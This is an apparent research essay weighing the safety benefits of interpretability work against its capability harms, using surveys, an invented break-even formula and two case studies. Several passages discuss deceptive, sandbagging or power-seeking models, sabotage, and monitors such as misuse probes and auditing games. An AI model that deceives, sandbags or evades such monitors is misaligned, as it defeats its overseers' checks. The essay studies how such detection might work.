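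Projects that sound alike can differ on these questions. A crude method may be enough to find an input that makes a model misbehave, but not to show that no such input exists. Other projects need very little understanding. In mechanistic anomaly detection, for example, software would flag an answer that the model reached in an unusual way, even if nobody could explain the usual way. Steering looks weaker on the last question, because developers can already change a model's behaviour with prompts or further training.

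Participants were most enthusiastic about auditing, removing unwanted knowledge from models, anomaly detection, getting models to report what they know, and general scientific understanding. Since they had all chosen to attend a session on models' internals, their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how this work compares with other safety research. The questions are more valuable than the votes, because they make people think about whether a tool will work and whether anyone needs it. But the questions barely address harm, and among the eleven reasons it comes up clearly only once, when the leader warns that progress in interpretability could give people a false sense of security.

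### Rules for choosing safer topics

*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, which Elliot Mckernon wrote in July 2023 for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, starts from the harms instead. His simplest rule is to work on a safety topic that has no use in capability research. He advises people who want to stay in interpretability to choose one of its safer areas. In his view, anyone who works on a riskier area should be confident that the work will do more good than harm, keep track of how findings can help capability research, and be careful about who sees the results.

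He considered it much safer to find out what a model values than what it plans, because developers could use knowledge of its plans to make it better at planning. He also thought it much safer to explain models to humans than to other AI systems. Work on a single small network, such as the one that learned clock arithmetic, seemed unlikely to help anyone build a better model. He was unsure about research that would tie a model's internal symbols to real concepts. It might let people build human values into a system, but might also remove a current limit on what AI can do. One reader thought this research was clearly worth doing, since a more capable model that people can control may be safer than a less capable one that they can't.

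These rules are easy to apply, but they rank topics only by harm. A study of clock arithmetic may be harmless but do little for safety. The preference for values over plans could exclude some of the most useful work, because to stop a model from sabotaging a computer system, overseers need to know what it is about to do.

Mckernon recognised two complications. If cautious researchers leave the field, companies may carry on the work with less care, though he suspected that there were so many commercial researchers that the departures would make little difference. And if somebody is going to deploy extremely powerful AI regardless, interpretability becomes more valuable and its side effects matter less. Both points depend on quantities he did not estimate.

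### What experts would fund

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part. For each area they knew well, they rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings.

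| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and similar dangers | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
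| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| Getting models to report what they know | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |

The two areas closest to interpretability came 12th and 13th, behind several kinds of testing and monitoring. This gives some support to Segerie's view that other work deserves priority, but a single rating could change the ranking. If one of the three experts who gave research on models' reasoning the highest mark for importance had chosen 4 instead, its product would have fallen to about 16.3, below that of the area in 15th place. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote that every area in their top 15 averaged at least 4 on both scales, but research on models' reasoning scored only 3.5 for tractability. They advised readers to treat the results as directional. Because they mainly invited people who had written important papers in the areas, many experts were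 probably rating their own field.

The experts did not rate harm or say whether another method could solve the same problem. In a written comment, one of them worried that work on forecasting new abilities might also make AI more capable, which could cancel out its benefit to safety. That area still ranked first, because the score was importance multiplied by tractability and did not include harm.

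Other surveys measure enthusiasm or influence. *What should AI safety be trying to achieve* reports informal interviews in which people were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, behavioural tests and governance research. Its writer warned that the interviews were not a systematic survey of a representative group. *From Insights to Actions* combines an analysis of citations among more than 185,000 papers on language technology with a survey of 138 researchers. These researchers build on findings from interpretability and related analysis, and consider this work important for progress in their field. This is good evidence that people use the research, but Leventov would want to know how much of the progress made AI safer and how much made it more capable.

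### A break-even calculation

Weighing benefits against harms requires a common unit. The calculation below uses percentage points of the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

*benefit = q × c × s*

*harm = m × k + n*

- *q* is the chance that the tool works in time.
- *c* is the chance that a working tool changes a decision that other methods would not have changed.
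- *s* is the fall in risk when it does.
- *m* is the number of months by which the research brings dangerous AI forward.
- *k* is the risk that each of those months adds.
- *n* is the risk from new dangers such as false assurance.

Suppose a large research programme has a *q* of 0.3, a *c* of 0.2 and an *s* of 5 percentage points. The benefit is 0.3 × 0.2 × 5, or 0.3 points. If *k* is 0.1 points and *n* is 0.05, the programme breaks even when *m* is 2.5 months, because 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.05 = 0.3. The programme lowers the overall risk by 0.15 points if it brings dangerous AI forward by one month, and raises it by the same amount if it brings dangerous AI forward by four months.

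The next table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Benefit in points | Break-even point in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| *q* falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| *c* falls from 0.2 to 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| *c* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.75 | 7 |
| *s* falls from 5 points to 1 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| *k* falls from 0.1 points to 0.02 | 0.30 | 12.5 |
| *n* rises from 0.05 points to 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |

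The benefit is a product, so doubling *c* increases it as much as doubling *q*. Making a detector twice as likely to work therefore adds as much benefit as making the company twice as likely to act on the detector's warnings. If the new dangers are as large as the benefit, any acceleration makes the programme harmful on balance.

The formula treats *q* and *m* as independent, which makes interpretability look slightly too good, because researchers have less time to finish their tool when dangerous AI arrives sooner. If each month of acceleration lowered *q* by 0.03, the break-even point would fall from 2.5 months to about 1.9.

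### When several terms change together

Hobbhahn and Chan, among others, expected interpretability's usefulness for safety and for capabilities to rise together. If so, greater success makes a clearly good programme better and a clearly bad one worse. Suppose that *q* and *m* both double. A programme that originally brought dangerous AI forward by two months goes from a net benefit of 0.05 points to one of 0.15, while a programme that originally brought it forward by four months goes from a net harm of 0.15 points to one of 0.25. At three months, doubling doesn't change the net effect, because it adds 0.3 points to both the benefit and the harm.

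This can't go on forever, because *q*, a probability, cannot exceed 1, while *m* can keep growing. Once a tool is certain to work in time, any further insight that speeds up AI does harm without making the tool more likely to work.

Secrecy would lower both terms. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares accepted that publishing could in principle bring dangerous AI closer and still improve humanity's chances, but he suspected that in practice it doesn't. If open research brings dangerous AI forward by two months and secret research by only half a month, secrecy avoids 0.15 points of harm and is worthwhile as long as *q* stays above 0.15, half its original value. The case for secrecy is much weaker if open research does little to speed up AI. If *m* is half a month, secrecy that removes three quarters of the acceleration is worthwhile only if it lowers *q*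 by less than an eighth. Secrecy could also lower *c*, because companies can't act on the results of a tool they don't know about.

1a3orn would accept six months of faster AI progress in exchange for tools that everyone uses. With the original *k* and *n*, the harm from this trade would be 0.65 points, more than twice the original benefit. But tools used that widely would probably have a higher *q* and *c* as well. If these rose to 0.6 and 0.4, the benefit would be 1.2 points, and the trade would be a good one.

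The calculation has so far compared interpretability with doing nothing. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wanted people to pursue each of their aims directly, which raises the standard. Suppose the same researchers could instead lower the risk by 0.2 points through behavioural tests, without speeding up AI. Interpretability would then need a net benefit of more than 0.2 points, and the limit on how much it could speed up AI and still be the better choice would drop from 2.5 months to half a month. If the alternative lowered the risk by 0.25 points or more, interpretability could not beat it even if it didn't speed up AI at all.

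All these figures describe a whole interpretability programme, which can be well worth having even if joining it is a poor choice for the next researcher. That choice depends on how much one more person would change each term. If increasing the staff by a tenth raises *q* from 0.30 to 0.31, all the new recruits together add only 0.01 points of benefit.

### Which numbers are guesses

The evidence is strongest for *q*, at least for existing tools. Google DeepMind's probes detect misuse in real traffic, whereas investigators in the British sandbagging game did no better than chance with any method. Nobody can predict from these results how well a tool will work on a future model that hides its aims.

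Studies such as AuditBench measure what investigators find rather than what developers decide, so they provide little direct evidence about *c*. When a company automatically checks prompts with a probe, the result clearly has an effect. For decisions about whether to release a model, estimates of *c* are mostly guesses.

Designs such as H3 provide partial evidence about *m*, but not enough to estimate it in months. Experiments also show how some of the dangers in *n* arise, for instance when training ruins a detector, but not how often a developer would keep trusting the ruined detector or how much damage this would do.

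Both *s* and *k* are guesses, because they depend on how dangerous advanced AI will be and what would prevent a disaster. The guess about publishing norms under Hobbhahn and Chan's post (10% of the speed of capability research, and 0.1 to 1 points of extinction risk) gives a rough range for *k*. If dangerous AI is five years away, 10% is six months, so each month is worth roughly 0.02 to 0.17 points. With the other invented values unchanged, the break-even point could range from 15 months down to 1.5.

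The uncertainty about the benefit is even greater. A pessimist might choose 0.1 for *q*, 0.05 for *c* and 1 point for *s*, which gives a benefit of 0.005 points. An optimist who chose 0.5, 0.5 and 10 would get 2.5 points, 500 times as much. They can't settle their disagreement with the formula, but they can use it to see which number they disagree about most.

### A probe that detects misuse today

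The six questions from the start of this report are much easier to answer for some projects than for others. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) argues that researchers who apply simple tools such as probes and steering to concrete problems can quickly develop ways to monitor and control models, with immediately measurable effects. A probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks is a good example.

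The research produces a probe that scores each prompt. A company's safety team uses the score to decide whether to block the answer or pass the prompt to a slower, more accurate monitor. The probe can therefore change many decisions a day without requiring any executive to accept a surprising discovery about how the model thinks.

Without the probe, the company could have a language model read the prompts, so the probe's counterfactual value depends on how many prompts the company would pay to check. Suppose it would check one prompt in a hundred, and users send 10,000 harmful prompts a year. A language model that catches 85% of the harmful prompts it reads would find about 85, while a probe that reads every prompt and catches 70% of the harmful ones would find 7,000. But if the company would have paid to check every prompt anyway, the probe saves money but doesn't improve safety.

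The harms are fairly small. A misuse probe reveals very little about how to build a more capable model. It may block legitimate security researchers, and the company may rely on it too much when attackers adapt. Timing is not a problem, because Google already uses such probes. The company can check whether its probe is failing by having testers send new kinds of disguised attacks. It should replace the probe if a language model becomes cheap enough to check everything and catches more.

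With invented values of 0.95 for *q*, 0.3 for *c* and 0.1 points for *s*, the benefit is just under 0.03 points. If the work brings dangerous AI forward by 0.05 months, *k* is still 0.1 and *n* is 0.005, the harm is 0.01 points. The net benefit is small but fairly secure, since it would remain positive even if *c* were halved.

### Full reverse engineering of a future system

The case for much deeper understanding starts from the most serious dangers. Amodei argues that developers may unintentionally create deceptive or power-seeking models, and that dealing with this will require a much clearer view inside models. A more demanding aim is to reverse engineer an advanced model completely and certify it as safe before deployment.

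The product would be a complete explanation, but researchers have to decide what counts as complete. *How interpretability can be impactful* lists three standards that Olah had suggested. The first is to have a theory of what every neuron does and show, layer by layer, that the weights produce that behavior. The second is to account for every weight. The third is to understand the network well enough to write its weights by hand without consulting the original. By 2022 researchers had met all three standards for parts of networks, such as circuits that detect curves, but not for any whole non-trivial network.

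A company's leaders or a regulator would use the certificate to decide whether to release the model. The plan looks most attractive here because a reliable certificate, if the people in charge respected it, could change a decision that no other method would have changed.

The possible harms are also much larger than for a probe. They include the capability gains that Bushnaq expected from this level of understanding, and false assurance from a wrong certificate.

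Timing is the plan's greatest weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* says that strategies which worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models. Nanda's doubts that interpretability can be highly reliable, in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, apply even if models cannot deliberately hide their thoughts.

Suppose that full reverse engineering has a *q* of 0.02, a *c* of 0.6 and an *s* of 10 points. The benefit is 0.12 points. If the work is expected to bring dangerous AI forward by one month, and *k* and *n* are 0.1 and 0.05 points, the harm is 0.15 points, slightly more than the benefit. With a *q* of 0.05, the benefit would be 0.3 points, twice the harm. The programme therefore does more good than harm only if *q*, the chance of success, is above 0.025, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

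Supporters could make the question easier to answer by agreeing in advance on what would count as failure. One suitable test is an auditing game, in which an auditor looks for faults that an opponent has planted in a network. An auditor with a complete explanation of the network should win almost every time, even if the opponent knows the auditor's tools. Funders could start with small networks and set a deadline for each larger size. If auditors still regularly lost on small networks after several years, funders would have a good reason to spend the money on something else.
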